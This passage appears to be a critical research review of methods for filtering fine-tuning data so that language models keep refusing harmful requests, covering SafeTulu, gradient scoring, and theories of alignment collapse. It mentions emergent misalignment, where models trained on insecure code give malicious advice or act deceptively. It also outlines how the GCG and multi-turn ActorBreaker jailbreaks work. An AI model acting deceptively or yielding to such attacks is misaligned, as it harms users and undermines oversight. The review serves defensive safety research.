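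SEAL can put too much weight on a few examples. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that 5% of the examples in SEAL's own mixed dataset received 42% of the total weight, leaving many of the others with weights too close to zero to rank reliably. They added a penalty for concentration, which reduced the 42% to 13%. They then tested SEAL with and without the penalty on medical answers, a fifth of which GPT-5.6 Sol had rated high-risk. Of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to patients' questions, 62.9% were safe after random removal, 64.7% with SEAL and 69.3% with SEAL plus the penalty.

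Removing whole examples may also be too coarse. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each token by comparing its loss under a model trained on harmful data with its loss under one trained on useful data. They exclude the most suspicious 10% of tokens from training and keep the rest of each answer. On SEAL's mixed dataset, this gave Llama 3 8B a HEx-PHI win rate of 87.5%, compared with 68.8% for SEAL. Removing whole examples based on their average token score worked much worse.

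## Filtering a large instruction dataset by gradient similarity: SafeTulu

GradShield was tested on small datasets, but a developer turning a base model into a chat model may train it on close to a million examples. The Tulu 3 dataset, for instance, has 939,343, covering mathematics, code, conversation, safety and other subjects. Reddy and colleagues scored every example by its gradient, removed the 20% most similar to harmful answers, and released the rest as SafeTulu.

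### How SimpleLoRIF compresses a gradient

They needed gradients small enough to store, so they simplified a method from *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) and called the result SimpleLoRIF. LoRIF handles each layer separately. With activations $a_t$ and error signal $e_t$ at token $t$, the layer's gradient is a large matrix, the sum of $e_t a_t^\top$ over all the tokens. LoRIF never builds this matrix. It first multiplies the activations and error signals by fixed random matrices, $P$ and $Q$, which shrink each one to a short vector (32 numbers in SimpleLoRIF). It then adds up the products of the short vectors:

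$$M = \sum_t (Q^\top e_t)(P^\top a_t)^\top.$$

Random projection preserves dot products on average, so similar gradients should stay similar after compression. $M$ still has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. LoRIF therefore finds two vectors, $u$ and $v$, whose product $uv^\top$ comes closest to $M$, and stores only those, which takes 64 numbers. The similarity between two examples is

$$s(z,z') = \sum_{\ell} (u_\ell\cdot u'_\ell)(v_\ell\cdot v'_\ell),$$

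where the sum runs over the layers. Each term has the same form as the earlier factorisation for a single token, with $u$ standing in for the error signal and $v$ for the activations. An answer with many tokens has a more complicated gradient, and the two vectors keep only its strongest pattern. If $M$ were a 2 × 2 matrix with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the stored version would keep the 3 and lose the 1.

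### Two shortcuts

LoRIF also corrects for the curvature of the loss. The correction shrinks directions that many training gradients share, so that an example doesn't score highly just because its gradient resembles many others. SimpleLoRIF omits this correction because Reddy and colleagues reason that they only need to rank examples, not predict how much the loss will change.

The correction can also change the ranking, so that reasoning isn't quite right. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 1) and two candidates have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their dot products with the harmful gradient are 2 and 1. If the first direction is very common and the correction divides its contribution by 4, the scores become 0.5 and 1, and the second candidate ranks first.

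When Li, Le and colleagues dropped the correction on a small GPT-2 model, the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining fell from 0.31 to 0.06. On OLMo 3 7B, a measure based on one further training step fell less, from 0.55 to 0.41. Both tests used raw dot products, whereas SimpleLoRIF normalises its gradients, which may recover some of the lost accuracy.

The other shortcut provides most of the speedup. SimpleLoRIF computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up the model), so the backward pass can stop early. To choose the number of blocks, Reddy and colleagues trained a model on maths problems and checked whether the test problems it had newly learned to solve had gradients closer to those of the training data than the other test problems did. They measured this by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen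 newly solved problem scores higher on similarity than a randomly chosen problem from the rest (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight added little.

An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and the test did not involve refusals. In LARF, the layer identified as most tied to refusal was near the middle of the network, and activations from the deepest layers selected less damaging examples. Gradients may behave differently, but there is no comparison of them across blocks on a safety task. The mathematics test also suggested that a smaller scoring model loses too much quality, yet the model used to score Tulu 3, Qwen 3 0.6B, has only 0.6 billion parameters.

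The speed is impressive, though. Scoring needed about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 32 examples per second on each.

### How SafeTulu chooses what to remove

The reference set contains 43,469 unsafe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset SQSD uses for its safety direction. Averaging all their gradients would mix different kinds of harm, so Reddy and colleagues group the gradients into clusters and score each candidate by its cosine similarity to the average of the nearest cluster. A candidate can then get a high score even if it resembles only the answers about fraud, for example.

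The score doesn't subtract similarity to safe answers, which is surprising because He and colleagues found that using harmful examples alone gave poor rankings of both Alpaca and Dolly. A harmful-only reference may work better here because it has thousands of examples instead of ten. The clusters might also help, and so might taking the gradient over the whole text rather than the first ten answer tokens, which He and colleagues used. SafeTulu changes all of these at once, so we can't tell from the results which matters.

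### Safety after filtering

Reddy and colleagues trained four models on the filtered data and attacked them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This attack adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to repeatedly adjust the string, making a compliant answer more likely. They started from 20 exclamation marks and ran 500 rounds of adjustment for each request. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and an automated classifier judged the replies.

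The table gives the ASR averaged over three training runs, with standard errors in brackets. Each filter removed 20% of the data.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% (0.7) | 38.0% (1.5) | 48.3% (0.3) | 11.7% (0.3) |
| Random removal | 52.0% (2.1) | 40.0% (0.6) | 48.0% (1.0) | 9.7% (0.7) |
| Text-reading judge | 47.3% (1.2) | 39.0% (1.6) | 46.3% (2.3) | 8.7% (0.7) |
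| Gradient matching | 46.3% (2.6) | 35.3% (2.0) | 49.0% (1.2) | 9.3% (0.7) |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% (1.5) | 30.3% (0.3) | 41.3% (2.4) | 7.0% (0.6) |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR on every model. The paper's headline claim of a reduction of up to 22% refers to the relative fall on Qwen, where the ASR dropped by 10.7 percentage points. The larger Llama's ASR fell by 40% in relative terms, but it started so low that the drop was less than five points.

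SafeTulu's advantage over random removal ranged from 15 points on Qwen to 2.7 points on the larger Llama. Gradient matching with the two-sided score of He and colleagues changed the ASR by less than three points on every model.

GCG is a demanding test because the attacker needs access to the model's weights, whereas most of the other studies ask harmful questions directly. Reddy and colleagues do not report ASR for requests without an attack, so SafeTulu may make refusals harder to break without changing how often a model refuses in ordinary use.

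They also used ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with innocent questions about people or things connected to a harmful subject, then steers the conversation towards the harmful request over several turns, rephrasing whenever the model refuses. An attack counts as successful if any reply in any of the conversations is unsafe.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
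|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 43.0% (4.4) | 42.7% (0.7) | 47.0% (1.2) | 41.7% (1.5) |
| Random removal | 41.7% (2.7) | 43.3% (2.0) | 46.0% (0.6) | 43.7% (1.2) |
| SafeTulu | 36.3% (1.2) | 39.7% (0.3) | 43.3% (1.2) | 37.7% (2.3) |

SafeTulu was again the safest on all four models, but only by 3 to 7 points over the full dataset. The larger Llama resisted most GCG attacks, but ActorBreaker succeeded against it about as often as against the smallest models. The original ActorBreaker study used GPT-4o to plan its conversations, while Reddy and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which probably made the attack weaker.

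Filtering barely reduced the models' abilities. Across six tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, code and medicine, the four models trained on SafeTulu never scored more than one point below those trained on the full dataset. Qwen improved by up to 9 points, but its full-data runs varied widely, and random removal produced some of the same gains. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate changed by less than four points on every model, so the models didn't become safer by refusing everything. That rate was already high, at between 50% and 71%.

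### How much to remove

Removing more data doesn't keep helping. This table gives the GCG results for Llama 3.2 1B as the share removed increases.

| Share removed | Text-reading judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% (1.5) | 38.0% (1.5) |
| 5% | 36.3% (1.9) | 35.0% (1.5) |
| 10% | 35.0% (1.5) | 33.7% (1.2) |
| 20% | 39.0% (1.6) | 30.3% (0.3) |
| 40% | 43.0% (2.5) | 39.0% (0.6) |

Filtering by gradients lowers the attack success rate (ASR) until 20% of the data has been removed, but the ASR returns to its starting value at 40%. Filtering with the judge, which reads the text, gives its lowest ASR at 10%. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the gradient filter finds about twice as much harmful data as the judge, and that both filters eventually remove data that supports safety.

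Random tie-breaking is a simpler explanation for the judge's early decline. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, rates each example's safety in whole numbers from 0 (safe) to 5. When the cutoff falls among examples with equal scores, a random draw decides which ones to remove. The removal rates suggest that many examples were removed this way.

| Part of Tulu 3 | Gradient filter removed | Judge removed |
|---|---|---|
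| NuminaMath (maths with code) | 7.9% | 15.4% |
| PersonaHub (generated tasks) | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| Persona Math (word problems) | 17.2% | 15.6% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 18.7% | 28.2% |
| WildJailbreak (safety training) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| WildGuardMix (safety training) | 41.0% | 44.3% |

The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each maths and programming set, and no part of the dataset lost a smaller share. This would happen if the judge scored nearly all of those examples 0 and the random draw then removed about 15.4% of all examples with that score. In that case, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and nearly three-quarters of the examples removed at the 20% setting were chosen at random.

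Reddy and colleagues read the flat rates as a sign that the judge detects only surface content. But if the judge's scores no longer determined which examples to remove beyond about 5%, the main comparison is mostly between gradient filtering and random removal. At 5%, where the scores still determined what to remove, the gradient filter led by 1.3 points, well within the noise. The gradient filter clearly beats random removal, but it is much less certain that it beats careful reading. A judge with finer scores would make the comparison fairer. The reward model that Wang and colleagues tested gives such scores, and it came close to SQSD.

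### What the gradient filter removed

The gradient filter removed about 40% of the examples in Tulu 3's two large safety-training sets, twice its average rate. Each set contains 50,000 examples, so about 40,000 of the 188,000 examples the filter removed were meant to make models safer. One removed example answers a request about trading illegal pornography with "I'm sorry, but I can't fulfill this request." A similar example that the filter kept refuses to help with dogfighting and suggests legal activities with dogs.

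This may happen because the reference answers are all harmful. Refusals respond to the same kinds of request as harmful answers, so their gradients can overlap considerably, and the score subtracts nothing to cancel the overlap. The loss of safety examples could also explain why the benefit disappears at 40%. If the safety sets kept losing examples at twice the average rate, a 40% cut would remove about four-fifths of them. An obvious variation is to filter everything except the safety data. Reddy and colleagues don't test this, but their online tool can filter chosen parts of Tulu 3, so it would be easy to try.

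The researchers also compared the words in removed and retained examples within each part of the dataset. In NuminaMath, where a model writes code and reads the output, the filter was 1.71 times as likely to remove examples containing a Python error. In the word problems, it tended to remove narrative arithmetic, which carries quantities through a story one step at a time, and keep problems that set up equations. In PersonaHub, it tended to remove requests to "write a Python function" and keep problems that use calculus. The researchers suggest that direct answers may be risky because such answers teach a model to comply immediately.

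The evidence for these patterns is still weak, and Reddy and colleagues call them "suggestive rather than established". The filter removed little of NuminaMath overall. Even among the examples with Python errors, it removed only about 13%, compared with about 16% of the Python functions in PersonaHub and 20% of Tulu 3 as a whole. If the score is right, both groups are safer than typical Tulu 3 data. The programming examples in CodeAlpaca also fit the idea of directness poorly, because the filter tended to remove broad discussions of software design and keep answers with code that runs.

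Length explains only part of the selection. Removed examples were at least 20% shorter than retained ones in six of the 11 largest subsets and longer in two. In WildChat, removed examples were 11% longer on average, although they include an exchange where the user says "hi" and the model offers to help.

### Do these results measure damage to refusals?

The paper describes its subject as fine-tuning that erodes safety, which implies the models could already refuse before training on Tulu 3. But it doesn't state this, and it gives no ASR from before training. The models' names don't make it clear either, since the two Llama names and the Olmo name normally refer to base models, while Qwen 3 1.7B normally refers to the finished chat model.

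Judging by their test scores, the models seem more likely to have started as base models than as chat models, though the testing methods may differ. After training on all of Tulu 3, the larger Llama answered 68.5% of GSM8K problems correctly. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports 76.2% for the base version of the same model after training on this data, and 83.4% for Meta's chat version. The corresponding scores on a test of following precise instructions are 66.9%, 72.8% and 80.6%.

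Training a base model on Tulu 3 teaches it to refuse. The dataset has 110,983 examples about safety and requests a model should decline, nearly 12% of the total. A base Llama 3.1 8B trained on the full mix scored 93.1 on average across six safety tests, compared with 75.2 for Meta's chat version. If Reddy and colleagues started from base models, there were no existing refusals to weaken, and their experiment compares how well different versions of a dataset teach a model to refuse. Even if some models could already refuse, Tulu 3 may have strengthened their refusals.

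A developer training a chat model would still want the version that produces the lower ASR. But the result is little evidence of what happens when someone fine-tunes a finished model on ordinary data, which is what Qi et al. and He et al. studied.

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a version of OLMo 3 7B from before its instruction training on about 25,000 instruction examples. They tried to change seven behaviours by removing the examples most responsible for each, and refusal was the only one that filtering clearly changed. Training on programming problems alone produced most of the other behaviours to some extent but didn't increase refusals. So a model at this stage seems to learn to refuse from particular examples, and a filter can affect how well it learns this by changing which of them remain. SafeTulu's effect could therefore come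 partly from leaving a better selection of refusals.

Refusals do weaken later in the Tulu 3 recipe. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 after the next stage, DPO on preference data. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* also reports that DPO on this data made models substantially more likely to answer harmful requests. Filtering the preference data would be a better test of whether SimpleLoRIF can keep refusals from weakening, because the model could clearly refuse before that stage.

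### The emergent-misalignment test

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can connect training data with harm on an unrelated subject. In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave broadly. The model might give malicious advice or act deceptively in conversations that have nothing to do with programming.

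The test used two models, one Mistral and one Qwen, that other researchers had trained on insecure code. Reddy and colleagues asked each model questions unrelated to code and used Claude to pick out the clearly harmful answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure programming examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by each example's average gradient similarity to those answers. The AUC here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. They repeated the test with gradients from each model's original chat version.

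| Model | Gradients before insecure-code training | Gradients after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

After training, Mistral's gradients separate the two kinds of code well, and Qwen's separate them weakly. Before training, Qwen's gradients are barely better than chance, and Mistral's tend to rank the secure code higher. Smaller untrained Qwen models scored at most 0.590, and the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, was at chance.

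To predict emergent misalignment, a developer would have to compute the score on the model before training, where it doesn't work. The developer also wouldn't have the harmful answers to compare against, since the model gives those only after training. The test therefore supports using gradients to trace misbehaviour to its source once it has appeared, but not to predict emergent misalignment.

The high AUC may also partly reflect which examples the models had seen, rather than harm. The trained models had learned from the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and a model's gradients differ between text it has trained on and text it hasn't. Comparing the code with harmless answers from the same models would test this. If the AUC stayed near 0.865, the score would be detecting which examples the model had seen. Reddy and colleagues don't report that control or retrain a model without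 the high-scoring code.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did retrain after filtering. They first fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to broad questions were misaligned. Using gradients from the trained model, they scored each example by its contribution to those answers. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing examples at random barely changed the rate. They also trained on separate tenths of the ranking, and misalignment generally increased with the score across the whole range.

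These scores again require training the model first, but they identify examples that matter. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports a similar result for insecure code. Training on a small, highly ranked subset of a mixed dataset made a model score about ten times higher for "evil" behaviour than training on the whole dataset.

The same experiments show why a high AUC can be misleading. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice equally, WildGuard, a text classifier, identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998. Their gradient score reached only 0.917 but was at least as good for filtering, because it also carried information about which bad advice did the most damage.

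Filtering with a language model that reads the text can work better than using gradients when the harmful data is easy to recognise. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations and removed half the data with each method. The share of misaligned answers was 18.7% with no removal, 13.9% after random removal and 12.2% with a gradient method. It was zero with a language-model judge, which found 97% of the bad advice. This result doesn't directly apply to benign data like Alpaca, which has no such category for a judge to find.

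### One model's gradients, another model's training

SafeTulu's scores came from a very small Qwen model, but filtering with them helped models from two other families, including one 13 times larger. Changing models gave much less consistent results in the emergent-misalignment test. Replacing Mistral's harmful answers with Qwen's lowered the AUC only from 0.865 to 0.832 when the gradients came from Mistral, but replacing Qwen's answers with Mistral's lowered it from 0.604 to 0.247 when the gradients came from Qwen.

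An AUC of 0.247 is far below chance, meaning the secure code outscored the insecure code in about three out of four pairs. Both sets of answers were harmful, so a score that measured harm shouldn't reverse when one set replaces the other. Something else about the answers must affect the score, perhaps their length or style.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment transfers badly because its link to the training data is indirect. That may be true, but the two experiments also test different kinds of transfer. The emergent-misalignment test changes the source of the harmful answers and trains no new model. SafeTulu changes the model trained on the filtered data, which is the kind of transfer a developer cares about.

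Paulo and colleagues tested that second kind for bad advice. Scores from two runs of the same model had a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. When they filtered the data with other models' scores and retrained OLMo, filtering generally worked, but less well than with OLMo's own scores. Scores from models in the same family didn't clearly agree more than scores from models in different families.

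SafeTulu may lose some accuracy in the same way. In percentage points, the ASR under GCG fell most on Qwen 3 1.7B, the model most closely related to the scoring model, although four models are too few to show that this was the reason. Scoring Tulu 3 again with Llama 3.2 1B, then training that model on the filtered data, would show how much less effective the filtering is for Llama when the scores come from a different model.

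## Why refusals can fail without examples that resemble harm

Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to harmful answers, yet many attacks still worked on the trained models. One possible reason is that measuring similarity to harm once, before training, misses part of what weakens refusals. Two groups argued for versions of this idea in 2026. Springer, Lee and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that training can bend towards dangerous weights even when it starts at right angles to them. Guo, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that ordinary examples break refusals whether or not their gradients resemble those of harmful examples.

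### How training could curve towards harm

Curvature describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. A first-order score uses the slope at the start and does not include the curvature.

Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero. Refusals depend only on $y$, and any change in $y$ weakens them. Apart from a constant, the fine-tuning loss is

$$L = -x - xy.$$

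At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so training raises $x$ and does not change $y$. If harmful answers have a gradient along $y$, the dot product of the two gradients is zero, and gradient matching predicts no damage. But the slope in the $y$ direction is $-x$, so once $x$ has increased, training also raises $y$. If the training time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then early in the run $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $t^2/2$.

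At $t = 0.2$, $y$ is about 0.02, and at $t = 0.4$ it is about 0.08. If the damage to refusals is $50y^2$, it rises from 0.02 to 0.32. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, because $y$ grows with the square of the time and the damage grows with the square of $y$.

Springer and colleagues make the same argument for a full-sized model. Write $g$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original weights $\theta_0$, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which records how moving each weight changes the slope along every other. After a short time $t$,

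$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,Hg.$$

A first-order score uses only the first term. The second term is the bend.

The argument requires three conditions. Safety must depend mainly on a few directions in weight space, along which small moves change the model's safe answers a lot. The gradient $g$ must be almost at right angles to those directions, so that training looks harmless at first. And $Hg$ must point partly along them, with a strength of at least $\gamma$. The bend then carries the weights at least $\gamma t^2/2$ in the sensitive directions, on a scale that counts the most sensitive ones more heavily. The damage is half the square of that distance, so it is at least

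$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

In the toy model, $\gamma$ is 10, which gives 0.02 at $t = 0.2$, as before.

Springer and colleagues use this fourth-power law to explain why refusals seem to collapse suddenly. Damage too small to notice after 10 steps would be 16 times as large after 20 steps and 256 times as large after 40. But they define damage as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe answers, so the law doesn't directly predict an ASR.

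The bend also causes a problem for any method that scores examples one at a time. Suppose the toy loss is the sum of the losses on two examples, $-x$ and $-xy$. Training on the first alone never changes $y$, and training on the second alone changes nothing because its initial gradient is zero. Training on both weakens refusals, even though neither example's initial gradient overlaps with the harmful one.

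### What the proof leaves open

The derivation assumes that the original model is optimal for safety, although an appendix shows that a weaker condition is enough. It also assumes plain gradient descent in infinitely small steps, whereas real runs usually use Adam and random batches. Even under these assumptions, the law covers only the early part of training.

The published proof also does not establish the law, because it subtracts an error term that can grow as fast as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. At $t = 0.1$, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001, so the error could be ten times the damage that the proof is meant to establish. An extra assumption about movement outside the sensitive directions might close this gap.

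The sensitive directions can also turn as the weights change. A second appendix shows that the law then holds only if the bend has a larger effect than the turning. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but they don't show that real fine-tuning meets all of those conditions.

Their experiments do support the first condition. They took gradients from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Some concentration was certain, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can't have more than 100 sensitive directions. Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions is more useful. The strongest direction in each part of their baseline model accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

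Researchers still dispute whether safety has its own directions, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues that it doesn't. If useful training and safety share directions, the gradient may overlap from the start with the safety-sensitive directions, and the bend would matter less.

Springer and colleagues did not measure the bend, because calculating it for a large model takes too much compute. They also did not track damage over time, so they have no direct evidence for fourth-power growth. The late collapse in the SQSD experiments looks broadly similar, but other kinds of growth could produce it too.

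### A test that favours gradient matching

They did test an Overlap Score, which measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights along the sensitive directions. They describe it as a way to assess risk before deployment, but calculating it requires the fine-tuned weights, so it can't be used to screen data before training.

They fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' replies to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5. One dataset was the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected by gradient matching on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the average ratings for that set and three comparisons.

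| Training data | Qwen3, all weights | Llama 3.2, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama 3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| Top 100 by gradient matching | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the Overlap Score was higher for openly harmful examples and for two sets of bad medical and financial advice than for ordinary data. But it did not clearly separate ordinary data from the top Alpaca examples, the only harmless examples in the test chosen for the damage they do. Springer and colleagues suggest that compression noise or Alpaca's variety may explain this. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

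Gradient matching did better on the same data. The examples it selected were more damaging than random ones in three of the four comparisons, even though the gradients came from an older model. These are single figures with no measure of variation, but the gap of nearly two points on Llama 3.2 is large.

Under the same theory, examples whose gradients overlap most with the sensitive directions at the start should still do the most damage early on. Such gradients move the weights along those directions in proportion to $t$, so the damage grows with $t^2$. Suppose the data in the toy model pushes $y$ directly, at half the speed it pushes $x$. At $t = 0.1$, this push alone moves $y$ to about 0.05, ten times the 0.005 that the bend produces, so the damage is 100 times as large.

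### Low-scoring examples that still broke refusals

Guo and colleagues tested scoring more directly by training on the examples it ranked safest. They used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one as released, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. They fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 Alpaca examples, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as He and colleagues.

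The low-scoring examples come from two selection methods. One ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of openly harmful examples. The other is Self-Inf-N, from the outlier account of Guan and colleagues. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Llama 3.1 version | Before | Random 100 | Bottom 100 by similarity | Bottom 100 by Self-Inf-N |
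|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Every low-scoring set raised the ASR above 50%. Guo and colleagues conclude that examples whose gradients conflict with safety are sufficient for collapse but not necessary. They also say the top, random and bottom sets did comparable damage, but they give no figures for the top sets.

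"Comparable" understates the difference even for the other two. The least similar examples gave an ASR 9 to 29 points lower than random examples did. Results for what appears to be the same random-data test differ by up to 4 points elsewhere in the paper, so noise is unlikely to explain the larger gaps. Guo and colleagues describe the result more accurately in their detailed discussion, where they say that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is.

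The choice of scores is a bigger problem. They attribute the similarity ranking to He and colleagues, but describe comparing candidates only with harmful examples, which He and colleagues had already found doesn't work. Ranked that way, the bottom 100 Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 53.1%, almost the same as the figures here. Adding safe answers to the comparison lowered it to 3.8%.

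Examples with low similarity to harm may therefore still conflict with refusals in a way that a two-sided score would detect. Self-Inf-N can't detect this conflict either, because it measures only the size of a gradient, not its direction. Guo and colleagues show that an example can be damaging without a high score on either measure, but not that collapse can happen without any gradient conflict.

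The training also damaged the model unusually badly. On MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, the released Llama scored 68.6% before fine-tuning, 55.0% after 100 random Alpaca examples, and 28.0%, close to guessing, after 5,000. With LoRA, 100 examples left the MMLU score at 68.2% and the ASR at only 2.4%. Separating safe data from dangerous data with a ranking is harder when the training settings alone do so much damage.

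### When the model recognises harm but doesn't refuse

Guo and colleagues propose instead that safety training connects recognising a harmful request to refusing it. In their explanation, benign fine-tuning breaks this connection by changing the last few layers, so the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer refuses them.

The researchers first estimated sharpness, the curvature along the steepest direction, from the gradients of refusals. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in the matrix that produces the last layer's output rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals but only 1.2 for science questions. They argue that a small change in the last layer can therefore disrupt refusals much more than knowledge.

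But the rise in sharpness may be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause. The gradients were measured on a fixed set of refusals, and they grow as the model gives those refusals a lower probability. If the probability of a refusal's first word falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the error at that word rises from 0.01 to 0.1 and its square grows 100-fold, although the model still nearly always refuses. This doesn't explain why sharpness rose only in the last layers, so the location of the rise may still be informative.

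They then used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words those activations would make likely. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for complying words rose sooner and ended higher. This is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning made the tendency to comply stronger than the tendency to refuse, without erasing the latter.

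The experiment presented as causal is weaker evidence than it looks. It copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned model at the first word of the answer, which restored 96.9% of the difference between the two models' preferences for refusing. But only the output step comes after the last layer, so copying those activations almost determines the next word, whatever caused the damage. Swapping the weights of the last few layers between the two models would better test where the damage is.

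Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each reply with words such as "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples. The opening words may not make the model recognize harm again, since it might continue almost any apology with a refusal. Trying the same opening on harmless requests would show whether the model can still tell them from harmful ones.

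Other work, including Zhang and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3, supports the idea that recognition of harm survives fine-tuning. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that an internal direction for refusal still worked after adversarial fine-tuning, though slightly less well with more training examples. Openly harmful data may do deeper damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning rotated the internal directions related to harmfulness by an average of 54.4 degrees.

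The routing explanation is compatible with scoring examples, because even if every example weakens the same route, some can weaken it much more than others. The two-sided gradient score estimates how far an example would push the opening of a reply from refusing towards complying, which is the change Guo and colleagues describe.

### Does a low score still mean anything after longer training?

He and colleagues used the two-sided score on Alpaca to show that the choice of examples matters at a fixed training length. Zhang and colleagues tested that score on Llama 3.1, the model in the routing study, using LoRA and 1,000 Dolly examples. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 54.1% after training on the top-ranked examples and 12.1% after training on the bottom-ranked ones.

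That second figure is still higher than the 7.9% before fine-tuning, so a low score didn't guarantee safety. This may be partly a flaw in that particular score, because fine-tuning on the examples DataShield ranked safest gave an ASR of only 1.4%.

Neither study tests whether low-scoring data breaks refusals in a longer run. Springer and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect it. Guo and colleagues trained on low-scoring data only in short runs. Their longer runs used 5,000 Alpaca examples that weren't selected for low scores. With LoRA, the released Llama's ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score stayed at 65.3%. This is good evidence that damage can build up without a general loss of knowledge, but the larger sample would have included high-scoring examples too.

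More training doesn't always do more damage. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, the attack success rate was 75.4% after 100 examples and 71.2% after 5,000. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmful compliance could rise early in training on harmless data and then partly fall back.

The five-slice experiments with SQSD come closest to the missing test, because training on each slice lasted 1,250 updates. After training on the Dolly examples that LARF ranked safest, Qwen3 8B had an attack success rate of only about 1%. A score computed before training can therefore find data that stays safe for much longer than the 25 updates He and colleagues used, at least with LoRA on one model. LARF failed on Llama 2, however, so this may not hold generally.

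A direct test would be to train all of Llama 3.1's weights on the Alpaca examples ranked lowest by a two-sided score, and measure refusals after 25, 50, 100 and 200 updates. Repeating this with random examples from the same dataset would show whether the low-scoring data prevents the damage or only delays it.
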